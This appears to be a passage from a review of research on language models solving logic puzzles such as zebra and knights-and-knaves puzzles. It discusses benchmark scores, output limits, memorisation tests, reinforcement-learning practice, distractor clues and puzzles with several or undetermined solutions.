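Lin and colleagues concluded that the decline persisted in larger models and with more computing time, suggesting "inherent constraints" on language models. Later results don't support such a general conclusion. In June 2026, Skaisgiris and colleagues found o3-mini still first in ZebraLogic's public ranking, with 91.7%, but the ranking was out of date. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, had already listed several higher scores in September 2025.

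The report gives only overall scores, but we can use them to calculate a minimum score on the extra-large puzzles. A model that solves 97.5% of 1,000 puzzles misses 25. Even if all 25 were among the 200 extra-large puzzles, it would have solved 87.5% of that group. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each model, assuming the standard set of 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | All puzzles (%) | Extra-large puzzles, at least (%) |
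|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 96.1 | 80.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| o3 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 92.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 62.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 90.9 | 54.5 |

All seven models must have solved more of the extra-large puzzles than o1, which solved 42.5%. The accuracy of the best of them can fall only a little as puzzles get larger within ZebraLogic's range of sizes.

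Models without a separate reasoning phase have improved even more. In the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's chat model scores 89.3%, compared with 36.2% for the best ordinary model that Lin and colleagues tested. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that additional reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, raised the ZebraLogic score of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by four percentage points.

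Skaisgiris and colleagues present their solver-assisted system's 97.9% as a new record, about six points above o3-mini. But its lead over Qwen3-235B-Thinking on its own is four puzzles in 1,000, although their system used a much smaller model.

A high score on zebra puzzles doesn't guarantee success on other grid puzzles. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* also tested the seven models on 100 difficult sudokus. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the best on ZebraLogic, solved 2% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none, while o3 solved 70%. Sudokus also require elimination, search and careful bookkeeping, so the zebra scores must partly reflect something more specific, such as practice with this type of puzzle. Some researchers even train models on ZebraLogic itself. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* used 250 of the puzzles for training and 700 for testing.

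### The effect of the output limit

Smaller models still do worse as puzzles grow, but many of their failures are unfinished answers. Li and colleagues gave three sizes of Qwen3 all 1,000 puzzles, three times each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The table shows how the answers ended.

| Model | Correct (%) | Cut off (%) | Finished but wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.0 | 39.6 | 11.4 |
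| Qwen3-8B | 70.2 | 27.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 22.9 | 1.7 |

When Qwen3-32B finished an answer, it was right about 98% of the time. A higher limit would probably raise its score, but these figures don't show by how much, because the unfinished puzzles are likely to be the harder ones. Li and colleagues found that dead ends took up a larger share of the models' working in answers that were cut off.

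A tight token limit can by itself cause a steep decline. Skaisgiris and colleagues set a limit of 4,096 tokens and compared two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one trained to follow instructions directly and one trained to reason at length.

| Version | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Thinking | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

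The thinking version's scores fall about as steeply as GPT-4o's did. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead a model to dwell on irrelevant details and become confused. The 4,096-token limit is a simpler explanation, since a model that writes more working will reach it sooner. At o1-preview's rate of 400 tokens per conflict, the limit would allow only about ten conflicts. The larger thinking model in the same family scored 97.5% in Meituan's tests, which also suggests that training a model to reason at length doesn't make it bad at these puzzles.

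Lower scores on larger puzzles can therefore mean that a model reasoned incorrectly, stopped early, or reached its token limit. Scores by puzzle size are hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the token limit and the number of unfinished answers.

### Harder and larger grids

Puzzles of similar size can differ greatly in difficulty. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini solved 88% of ZebraLogic's large puzzles. It solved 42% of Bruun and Smart's puzzles with four houses and five attributes, which belong to the same size group. Bruun and Smart attribute the whole 46-point difference to the five irrelevant clues in each of their puzzles. But they estimate that those clues lowered the score by about 15 percentage points, give or take 7, so something else must have contributed.

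Jeon and colleagues built 500 puzzles, called ZebraLogic-Hard, to be harder than the originals. The search spaces are roughly the same size, but Z3 runs into many more conflicts. They solved 90.4% of these puzzles with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks, fills them in any order, and can blank out an entry again. At each stage, it gives a probability for every possible entry in every blank. The researchers averaged the highest probability for each blank to get the model's mean confidence. Mean confidence rose steadily on puzzles the model solved, but often dropped after a wrong entry on puzzles it got wrong, so they used it to decide when to search or revise.

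Two much larger left-to-right models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below 90.4% on the same puzzles, despite extensive reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of LLaDA, reached 36.6% with its best search method. Jeon and colleagues see this as evidence that writing from left to right is itself a handicap. But they had trained LLaDA on 30,000 zebra puzzles, so its advantage over the two large models may come from that training. The high scores on the original ZebraLogic also show that left-to-right models can solve grids of up to six houses.

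Small models working alone solved almost none of the ZebraExtreme puzzles, which have seven or eight houses. Skaisgiris and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b reached the token limit on every puzzle without answering. Qwen3-30B-Instruct got 14.6% of the cells right, about as many as random filling would. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't show at what puzzle size the strongest models of 2026 would begin to fail.

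## Telling inference from memory

People who doubt that language models reason often say the models only match patterns. On a logic puzzle, that could mean recalling a published answer, recalling the answer to a similar puzzle, or applying a procedure learned for puzzles of that kind, which is the only one of the three that involves working out the answer.

### What "pattern matching" can mean

Models are mainly at risk of recalling a published answer when the puzzle is famous, like the 1962 zebra puzzle. It is harder to spot when a model recalls the answer to a similar puzzle. In the earlier puzzle about Oliver and Zoey, Oliver's statement makes Zoey a knave. Her claim that Oliver is not a knight is therefore false, so he is a knight. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) changes Zoey's statement to "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight". Oliver's statement still makes Zoey a knave,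 so her new statement is false and Oliver is a knave too. A model that reused the earlier puzzle's answer would still call him a knight.

A model might solve knights-and-knaves puzzles by supposing that one speaker is a knight and looking for a contradiction. If it does this correctly, it is drawing inferences, and it can solve puzzles that nobody has written before. But this procedure may stop working if the rules change.

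Different tests separate these possibilities. The table shows roughly what to expect from each.

| What the model does | New puzzle | Old puzzle, new names and values | Old puzzle, one clue changed | Old puzzle, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a published answer | fails | fails | gives the old answer | gives the old answer |
| Recalls a similar puzzle's answer | usually fails | may succeed | gives the old answer | gives the old answer |
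| Applies a procedure for the genre | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | may fail |
| Reasons from the rules as stated | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, treat memorisation as the extreme case of "pattern-based reasoning", in which the model has seen the same problem before. They tested this idea on a different kind of puzzle. In its classic form, several children may have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. The children learn from one another's answers.

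Gabay and colleagues retold such puzzles with unfamiliar characters, such as gymnasts who know everyone's result but their own. Most of the models they analysed still solved them. When the researchers let each character see only a random selection of the others, the usual formula no longer worked and every model's accuracy fell sharply. They attribute the fall partly to unfamiliarity but acknowledge that the altered puzzles are also more complex. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that most of the models don't depend on the familiar stories than that they depend on a familiar procedure.

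### A score for memorisation

Xie, Huang and colleagues, whose knights-and-knaves generator was described earlier, set out to measure memorisation directly. (They are not the team behind *Logic-RL*.) They generated 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles for each size from three to eight speakers. For two speakers they made only 200 training puzzles, because few different ones exist, compared with about 10<sup>24</sup> for eight speakers.

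A further program makes six altered versions of each puzzle. Two change the logic, by replacing either a whole statement or one part of it so that the solution changes. The other four change the wording:

- unusual names for the speakers
- other words for "knight" and "knave"
- a different order of statements
- swapped roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth

The memorisation score combines accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves, and consistency is the share of those that it also solves after a change to the puzzle.

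memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 36 of those 90 after they are changed. Its consistency is 36/90, or 0.4, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, the share of puzzles it solved only in their original form. A model that reasons perfectly and a model that solves nothing both score 0, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

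Careless mistakes also raise the score. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a puzzle before and after the change, and the two attempts are independent, the probability that it solves only the original is *p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 0.25, even if *p* varies from puzzle to puzzle. A score well above 0.25 therefore suggests memorisation, if the altered puzzles are no harder than the originals.

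The altered puzzle that Xie and colleagues use as an illustration is flawed because it has two solutions. Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight. Oliver must be a knave, but Jacob can be either. The mistake may be only in the illustration, but if the test set contained such puzzles, a model could lose credit for a valid answer.

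### Memorisation and skill growing together

Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, by training them further on a chosen set of examples. They trained some versions on only puzzles and answers, and others also on solution steps written by a program. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of the training puzzles with three or five speakers.

Much of this was memorisation. On the eight-speaker training puzzles, the score was about 0.5 for several kinds of change, twice what careless mistakes could produce. Changes to the logic generally hurt performance more than changes to the wording, but this is weak evidence on its own. Models that recognise a reworded puzzle and recall its answer would show that pattern, but a model that solves the puzzles would also cope better with new wording than one that memorises whole texts.

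Unlike the other changes of wording, swapping the roles reduced accuracy almost to zero and brought Llama's memorisation score to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. A model that applied its usual procedure without adjusting for that definition would fail in the same way, so the high score need not mean that Llama had memorised individual answers.

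The same models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4o-mini gained on new puzzles after five passes through training sets that contained only puzzles and answers.

| Speakers in training puzzles | Tested on 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +28 | +5 | +7 | +6 | +7 | −5 | +7 |
| 3 | +32 | +35 | +34 | +29 | +29 | +5 | +15 |
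| 5 | +25 | +35 | +37 | +40 | +37 | +24 | +26 |
| 8 | +17 | +29 | +22 | +31 | +31 | +18 | +25 |

A model that solves eight-speaker puzzles after training on five-speaker ones must have learned something that applies to both, because remembered answers to the smaller puzzles cannot solve the larger ones. Training on two-speaker puzzles helped little with larger ones, perhaps because there were only 200 of them or because they are too simple for a model to learn much from. After training on 10,000 eight-speaker puzzles instead of 1,000, GPT-4o-mini solved about 90% of new puzzles with four or five speakers.

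Consistency on the training puzzles and the memorisation score both rose. This can happen because the model solves more puzzles overall. Suppose the model in the example above had earlier solved only 20 of the 100 puzzles, and could still solve four of those after they were changed. Its memorisation score would then have been 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. By the end, the number of puzzles it could solve only in their original form had grown from 16 to 54, and the number it could also solve after a change had grown from four to 36.

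Models trained with up to half the answers wrong still improved on new puzzles, another hint that they were not only memorising. A wrong answer is as easy to memorise as a right one, but only the right answers follow from the statements by a common rule. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on corrupted written solutions. It learned more slowly and less well when every solution contained one wrong step, and worse still when the steps were in random order, but its accuracy on new puzzles rose in both cases. The final answers were still correct and may have been enough to learn from.

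Xie and colleagues used a probe to see what the answers-only training had changed inside Llama. A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal states. They gave the model 200 true and 200 false statements about puzzles, recorded the output of each of its 32 layers, and used the classifier to separate the true statements from the false ones based on these outputs. Its accuracy was about 60% at the first layer and peaked at 95–97% around the 14th. For puzzles with more speakers, accuracy passed 85% at a later layer.

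The peak figure overstates how well the classifier works, because Xie and colleagues tested it on the same statements they had fitted it to. The comparison with the original Llama is more informative, since the classifier did much worse on that model's internal states. Fine-tuning had apparently taught Llama to represent whether a statement about a puzzle is true, but a classifier of this kind cannot show that the model uses this information to answer.

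Xie and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the puzzles while memorising many of them. The strongest evidence of reasoning is the gains on puzzles of other sizes, which recall cannot explain. Still, the models seem to have learned a procedure specific to this kind of puzzle, since it failed when knights became liars. The researchers say they don't know how the skill develops when a model is shown only answers.

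They found the same combination in zebra puzzles. After fine-tuning on grids with four or five houses, Qwen2.5-7B had memorised many of the training puzzles and often failed them when values were swapped, but it also did better on new grids.

### Two famous puzzles in disguise

Fine-tuning experiments show what a model does with puzzles it has certainly seen. For most models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the training data, but it very likely included famous puzzles. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, tested for recall with two of them, the zebra puzzle and the fish puzzle known as Einstein's riddle.

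Mystery-Zebra has 4,290 puzzles. Forty of them are the two originals and 19 variants of each, which keep the original's logic. For each original, one variant only rewords the clues in a uniform style, fifteen replace one to five attributes (drinks might become hobbies), and three keep the attributes but replace every value (yellow might become azure). The remaining 4,250 puzzles are new and range from very small grids to seven houses with seven attributes.

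Beyer and Reed report the share of cells filled correctly, which for five houses is 20% by random placement. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original fish puzzle, but fell to about 20% when all the attributes or all the values were new. DeepSeek-R1 did well with up to two new attributes and worse with more. Scores on the zebra puzzle were lower even before any changes, and with more than two new attributes only R1 ever did significantly better than chance.

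A model that relied entirely on recall would also decline gradually. If it remembered the rows for three attributes and guessed the other two, it would get 68% of the cells right. R1's mistakes fit this explanation. In the partly disguised puzzles that Beyer and Reed examined by hand, all of R1's errors were in the disguised rows. Someone solving the puzzle from the clues would need both kinds of row to make progress, so errors in one should spread to the other.

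The drop could instead mean that the disguise makes the text harder to read. Beyer and Reed argue against this mainly on the grounds that open-weight models did about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-72B, which did nearly as well as the GPT models on the original fish puzzle but got only 20% of the cells right on new puzzles with five houses and five attributes. It evidently couldn't solve such grids by inference, so it must have recalled the answer to the famous one.

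Beyer and Reed didn't test GPT-4o on their new puzzles, but Lin and colleagues' results give some indication of how it would do. GPT-4o solved only 0.5% of ZebraLogic's extra-large puzzles, the group that includes grids of this size. Its near-perfect score on the fish puzzle therefore also suggests recall.

The disguise may still affect how well models read the puzzles, since a model already at chance cannot do worse because of awkward wording. A direct test would disguise new puzzles in the same way and see whether scores drop, but Beyer and Reed didn't run one because they expected memory to have no effect on new puzzles. Wording clearly had some effect, because several models did better on the uniformly reworded zebra puzzle than on the original. Beyer and Reed suggest that the original's many passive sentences may explain the difference.

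The results also come from a particular generation of models. Most of those Beyer and Reed tested could not solve a new five-by-five grid, so they could only get a right answer from memory. The best models in Meituan's 2025 comparison solved most of ZebraLogic's extra-large puzzles, so they wouldn't need to remember the famous ones, though they still might.

### Fresh puzzles as training material

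Test designers can prevent models from recalling published answers by generating new puzzles for every test. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a set of over 100 generators for training and testing models, including one for knights and knaves. They say that generating puzzles removes concerns about memorisation because no two items are identical. Repeats are unlikely in puzzles with eight speakers, but there are too few different two-speaker puzzles to guarantee that none will repeat.

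A model can practice on a type of puzzle even if every test puzzle is new. A generator that produces unlimited test puzzles can also produce unlimited training puzzles, and a program can check the answers, which makes the puzzles convenient for reinforcement learning. *Logic-RL* made this use popular in early 2025. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven speakers. The model gained 2 points for a completely correct answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 if the program could not find an answer. It gained or lost another point depending on whether it followed the required format.

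Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight speakers rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-speaker puzzles, which weren't in the training set, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model's answers grew from an average of about 500 tokens to 2,000 as it began to check its work and explore alternatives.

After this practice, the small model did far better than GPT-4o, which averaged 37%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which averaged 42%. The figure for o1 is doubtful because it includes a score of 20% on eight-speaker puzzles, where the other Xie team reports 86%. The two tests must have differed in something besides the logic, perhaps the prompt or how a program read the answers.

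Xie, Gao and colleagues also used the memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers that the original model had written. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in memorisation, whereas fine-tuning raised accuracy only slightly while memorisation grew quickly. They summarise this as "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes". But they had picked the shortest correct answers for fine-tuning, which probably contained the least reasoning to learn from. The other Xie team's fine-tuned models both memorised and generalised.

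Training on these puzzles has since become routine. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) trains on 10,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles of each size and tests on more of the same. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) takes its puzzles from Reasoning Gym. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies how models forget during training, using three domains: knights and knaves, mathematics and programming.

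Smullyan's books and many imitations have been in print for decades, yet some researchers still describe knights-and-knaves puzzles as new to the models. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) states that the puzzles it trains a model on were not part of that model's original training. That may be true of those particular puzzles.

### Does the practice transfer?

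If practice on puzzles improved a model's reasoning in general, a high puzzle score would still be evidence of broader ability. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*When Domains Interact*, 2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 examples from one of four domains, then tested every copy on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Its "other puzzles" are 36 types from another generator.

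| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Practice on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training data and that reinforcement learning of any kind helped it use that knowledge. If so, the 24-point gain in mathematics is not evidence that the puzzles taught mathematical reasoning. The gain on other puzzles, where the model had less prior knowledge to use, was only 3.4 points.

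The gains are much smaller for a model that is already good at mathematics. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), practice on knights and knaves raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 45.75%, a relative gain of 2.78%. Zebra puzzles were among the most helpful for logic problems, while number grids such as sudoku sometimes made a model worse at them. *Logic-RL* reports improvements of 125% and 38% on two American mathematics competitions, but these are also relative gains, and a model that starts with few right answers can double its score by solving a few more problems.

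Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on their logic tasks. It gained 13.3 percentage points on tasks they classify as cognition and 9.1 on graph problems, but only 2.9 on algorithms, and it lost 0.8 on games.

Most of these studies count a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in a typical attempt. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, object that such a measure cannot distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of grid puzzle, none of them zebra puzzles, and gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 hard mathematics problems. The share solved at least once rose in stages:

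| Stage | Problems solved in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16 |
| After imitating correct puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek model | 23 |
| After standard reinforcement learning as well | 29 |
| With an added reward for unusual correct solutions | 36 |

This is the best evidence here that practice on puzzles can expand the range of other problems a model can solve. Part of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's style of reasoning rather than from the puzzles, but the later stages increased the gain without further examples from that model.

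The kind of logic in the training problems also matters. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to find which of several conclusions follows from a list of facts and rules. When all the rules were simple "if" statements, the model's average score on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 49.4% and levelled off at about 52%. When the rules also used "and", "or", "not" and "all", the average reached 60.1%. On the training task, the model also improved on longer proofs than it had practised, but at about three times the trained length it did no better than guessing. The step from seven speakers to eight in *Logic-RL* is modest by comparison.

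### What practice does to the test

Practice can change how a model solves puzzles as well as how many it solves. Maniparambil and colleagues classified short passages of their model's written working. During standard reinforcement learning, passages that proposed a hypothesis or backtracked fell by 95–98% on the training puzzles, while the model solved more of them. The researchers suggest that it had learned to recognise the right approach and no longer needed to explore alternatives. Stojanovski and colleagues similarly suspect that models learn "solution templates", because accuracy on many of their tasks drops steeply at harder settings. A practised model may therefore follow a familiar routine to solve a puzzle that a beginner would have to solve by search.

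A near-perfect score does not indicate broader ability. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compared the effects of training a small model on many separate Reasoning Gym tasks and found that the tasks it mastered completely did not transfer better than others. The best transfer came from tasks on which it ended with a middling score. Sudoku and similar grids transferred poorly to a broad reasoning test, even after accounting for puzzle length.

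Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how much practice can distort a comparison between models. All their models started at about 21% on knights and knaves. The copy trained on mathematics reached 30%, and the copy trained on the puzzles reached 98%. On mathematics, the two trained copies differed by only six points. Judging by the puzzle scores alone would greatly overestimate the difference in their general reasoning ability.

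Comparing models on fresh puzzles is fair only if they have had similar practice on that kind of puzzle, which outsiders often cannot check. Testers can instead change the task in ways the models are less likely to have practiced, such as making knights the liars or adding irrelevant clues. These changes help only while they are unfamiliar, since a program can generate altered puzzles for training as easily as standard ones.

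## Puzzles with a clue missing or irrelevant clues added

In a minimal puzzle, every sentence matters and the question always has an answer. Most other texts contain sentences that a reader can ignore, and many leave questions open. Researchers have tested how language models handle these conditions by adding irrelevant clues to puzzles and removing necessary ones.

### Irrelevant clues

Bruun and Smart used eight kinds of irrelevant clue in their zebra puzzles. Some are obviously irrelevant, such as that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. Others follow the pattern of a real clue. One, from the two-house puzzle described earlier, is that the person with glasses does not live in house 1. To discard it, the reader has to notice that glasses are not among the attributes to be placed. No irrelevant clue includes more than one value from the grid, so none can link two values.

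Bruun and Smart wrote five irrelevant clues for each puzzle, then made two more versions by deleting four or all five of them. All three versions had the same real clues. The puzzles used a row of Danish open sandwiches instead of houses. Averaged over 18 puzzle sizes, one irrelevant clue lowered o3-mini's puzzle accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and five lowered it by 3.2. These average drops are small because o3-mini solves small puzzles easily with or without irrelevant clues. On puzzles with four objects and five attributes, five irrelevant clues lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

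That figure has a standard error of 7 points, so the true drop could plausibly be from 1 to 29 points. Bruun and Smart seem to have calculated the error as if the two versions were unrelated sets of 100 puzzles. Comparing each puzzle with its own altered version would probably give a more precise estimate. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because four other sizes also had drops of more than twice the standard error.

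The different kinds of irrelevant clue affected o3-mini about equally. The weaker GPT-4o mini lost only 1.9 points on average, probably because it already failed most of the larger puzzles.

Bruun and Smart also compared Danish with English, using puzzles with four houses, five attributes and five irrelevant clues. o3-mini solved 33% of the Danish puzzles and 40% of the English ones, and its cell accuracy was almost the same in both languages. They report no significant difference, but with 100 puzzles in each language, the test could easily have missed a gap of ten points.

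*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, includes distracting clues in all but the largest of its zebra puzzles. Each question asks only for one person's position, so a guess is right one time in five on the smallest grids and one time in eight on the largest. The table shows the percentage of questions each of four models answered correctly.

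| Grid | Distracting clues | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | yes | 37.5 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 6 × 6 | yes | 38.9 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| 7 × 7 | yes | 36.5 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 55.4 |
| 8 × 8 | no | 16.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 74.0 |

The two strongest models did better on 8 × 8 grids without distracting clues than on 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 grids with them. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these models had seen many ordinary zebra puzzles in training but few with distracting clues. The two weaker models did worst on the 8 × 8 grids, scoring close to chance, so grid size apparently affected them more than distracting clues did.

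This is weaker evidence than Bruun and Smart's comparison, because no grid size appears both with and without distracting clues. The groups are also small. Judging from the percentages, there are 74 puzzles in the 7 × 7 group and 50 in the 8 × 8 group, so o3-mini's 19-point gain has a standard error of about 8 points.

Some of the wrong answers may have been unfinished. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8% on these puzzles, while guessing would give about 15%. According to Kazemi and colleagues, scores below chance mostly come from models that reached their output limit before giving a final answer.

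All the models in both studies date from early 2025 or earlier. Later models solve far more ordinary zebra puzzles, and some may have been trained on puzzles with irrelevant clues, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose much less accuracy.

### Default answers when several solutions fit

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, removed clues from 48 ZebraLogic puzzles until two, three or four solutions remained. The puzzles had three or four houses and three or four attributes. In one of them, the occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold. One is a Dane, one a Brit and one a Swede, and their favourite sports are basketball, tennis and soccer. Four clues remain:

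1. Eric lives in house 2.
2. The Dane's house is further right than Arnold's.
3. The Brit's house is further right than the tennis lover's.
4. The Brit does not live in house 3.

Clues 3 and 4 put the Brit in house 2 and the tennis lover in house 1. Arnold has someone to his right and Eric is in house 2, so Arnold is in house 1 and Peter is in house 3. Peter must then be the Dane, so Arnold is the Swede. But the clues don't determine whether Eric loves basketball and Peter soccer, or the other way round.

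Six models with freely available weights answered each puzzle 32 times. Hou and Tang call a model's most frequent valid answer its default. If a model chose evenly between two solutions, chance would usually put one ahead, with about 57% of the 32 answers on average. Across the 48 puzzles, the default's share was 24 to 42 percentage points higher than even choice would produce. Any two models had the same default on 66–95% of the puzzles, compared with about 39% if one of them had chosen evenly.

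A model might keep giving one solution because it can't find the others. To test this, Hou and Tang wrote an extra clue for each of the 136 solutions that ruled out the puzzle's other solutions. For the puzzle above, one such clue is that the soccer lover is in the third house. With these clues, the models found the other solutions about as reliably as their defaults, with differences of less than four points. They could therefore reach solutions they rarely gave without the extra clue. But the test doesn't show that they had considered those solutions when they first answered, and an extra clue also makes a puzzle easier.

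The order in which a puzzle lists its values strongly affected the default. Suppose a solver fills the grid house by house, tries the values in their listed order, and stops at the first complete solution. The example lists the sports as basketball, tennis and soccer, so this solver would give Eric basketball. All six models mostly gave that answer too. When Hou and Tang reversed the lists, the solution this solver would then reach first gained 30 to 52 points. Telling the models to search in a particular order also shifted their answers by 27 to 80 points.

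Hou and Tang use the search to predict answers and don't claim that the models compute them this way. The zebra puzzles couldn't show exactly which search order fits best, because searching house by house, attribute by attribute, or by the fewest remaining options gives the same solution on 41 of the 48 puzzles.

The prompt stated that some clues had been removed and that any arrangement fitting the rest was acceptable, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have detected the ambiguity on their own. Its results show that consistent answers are poor evidence that a puzzle has only one solution, because a user who asks a model 32 times, or asks several models, may get mostly the same grid even though another fits the clues equally well.

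A better check is to shuffle the clues and the lists of values before each request. Shuffling spread the answers more evenly over the possible solutions in all six models, and it worked better than asking for a random choice in the five models where Hou and Tang compared the two.

When a model overlooks a clue and two grids remain possible, its defaults also affect its chance of a lucky answer. A model with a strong default would give the same grid almost every time instead of half the time, so on any one puzzle it would be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Which it is may depend on an incidental detail, such as the order in which the puzzle lists the drinks.

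### Recognising an open question

Without the clue that Eric is the milk drinker, a solver can still fill in seven of the nine cells in the puzzle about Arnold, Eric and Peter. Arnold lives in house 2, and the remaining clues determine the house for every drink and hobby, but Peter and Eric could live in houses 1 and 3 in either order. A good answer would fill in the seven cells and say that the other two can't be determined. Refusing to answer would be a mistake, because most questions about the puzzle still have definite answers.

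*AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, accepts several kinds of response to an unclear question, including asking for clarification or acknowledging the ambiguity and answering each possible version. A model fails if it gives a single answer without a caveat. By this standard, if a missing clue leaves two possible grids, a model could pass by printing both and explaining that the clues allow either.

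Puzzles with several solutions also arise by accident. *SymStep* (2026), which presents a method for checking a model's reasoning step by step, reports that an automatic check found two puzzles in its own collection that each had two solutions.

Systems built for ordinary zebra puzzles may misinterpret a puzzle with a missing clue. In *EMMA* (2026), a system of AI agents keeps notes on how to solve zebra puzzles with code. According to the notes, an agent should look for a second solution before it answers and, if it finds one, check whether it left out or mistranslated a clue. If the puzzle itself lacked a clue, the agent would look for a mistake it hadn't made, as with NeuralExactCover's feedback.

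Kazemi and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether models recognise when a logic puzzle leaves an answer undetermined. Their collection includes puzzles about people who either tell the truth or lie, as in knights and knaves. In some, two people each say that the other tells the truth. Either both are truthful or both are lying, so their types are unknown. But if a third person says that the two are of the same type, that person must be telling the truth.

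Each question asks about three people, and a model has to get all three right. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Type of puzzle | Questions | Blind guessing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is "yes" or "no" | 40 | 12.5 | 77.5 | 100 |
| "Unknown" is also possible | 160 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 28.8 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than guessing on the puzzles with unknown types, and o3-mini fell from a perfect score to less than a third. These puzzles are harder in other ways too, since the reader has to work out what follows from each of two possibilities. The scores also don't show whether the models invented definite answers or said "unknown" too often.

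### Saying "unknown" too often

Models do make the second mistake. In another task that Kazemi and colleagues used, the model must use given facts and rules to label a statement as proved, disproved or unknown. One-third of the statements were unknown, but GPT-4o chose that label 82% of the time and o3-mini 66%. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the right proportion, with 40%. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to find a proof that exists and then answer "unknown".

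Such an answer means that the model failed to find a solution, not that it showed the question is open. For a zebra puzzle, a test could require two grids that fit every clue but give different answers to the question. A program could check both grids, and a model that had just given up could not produce them.

Some models also assume that one missing fact makes the whole problem unanswerable. Kazemi and colleagues gave them a list of objects and a series of changes to it, including the loss of a blue object. The text didn't specify which blue object was lost, but the final count was the same regardless. In 96.5% of these cases, GPT-4o said that the problem couldn't be solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 93.5% and o3-mini in only 8%. A reader of a knights-and-knaves puzzle could make the same error by refusing to say whether Dave is a knave because Bart's type is unknown.

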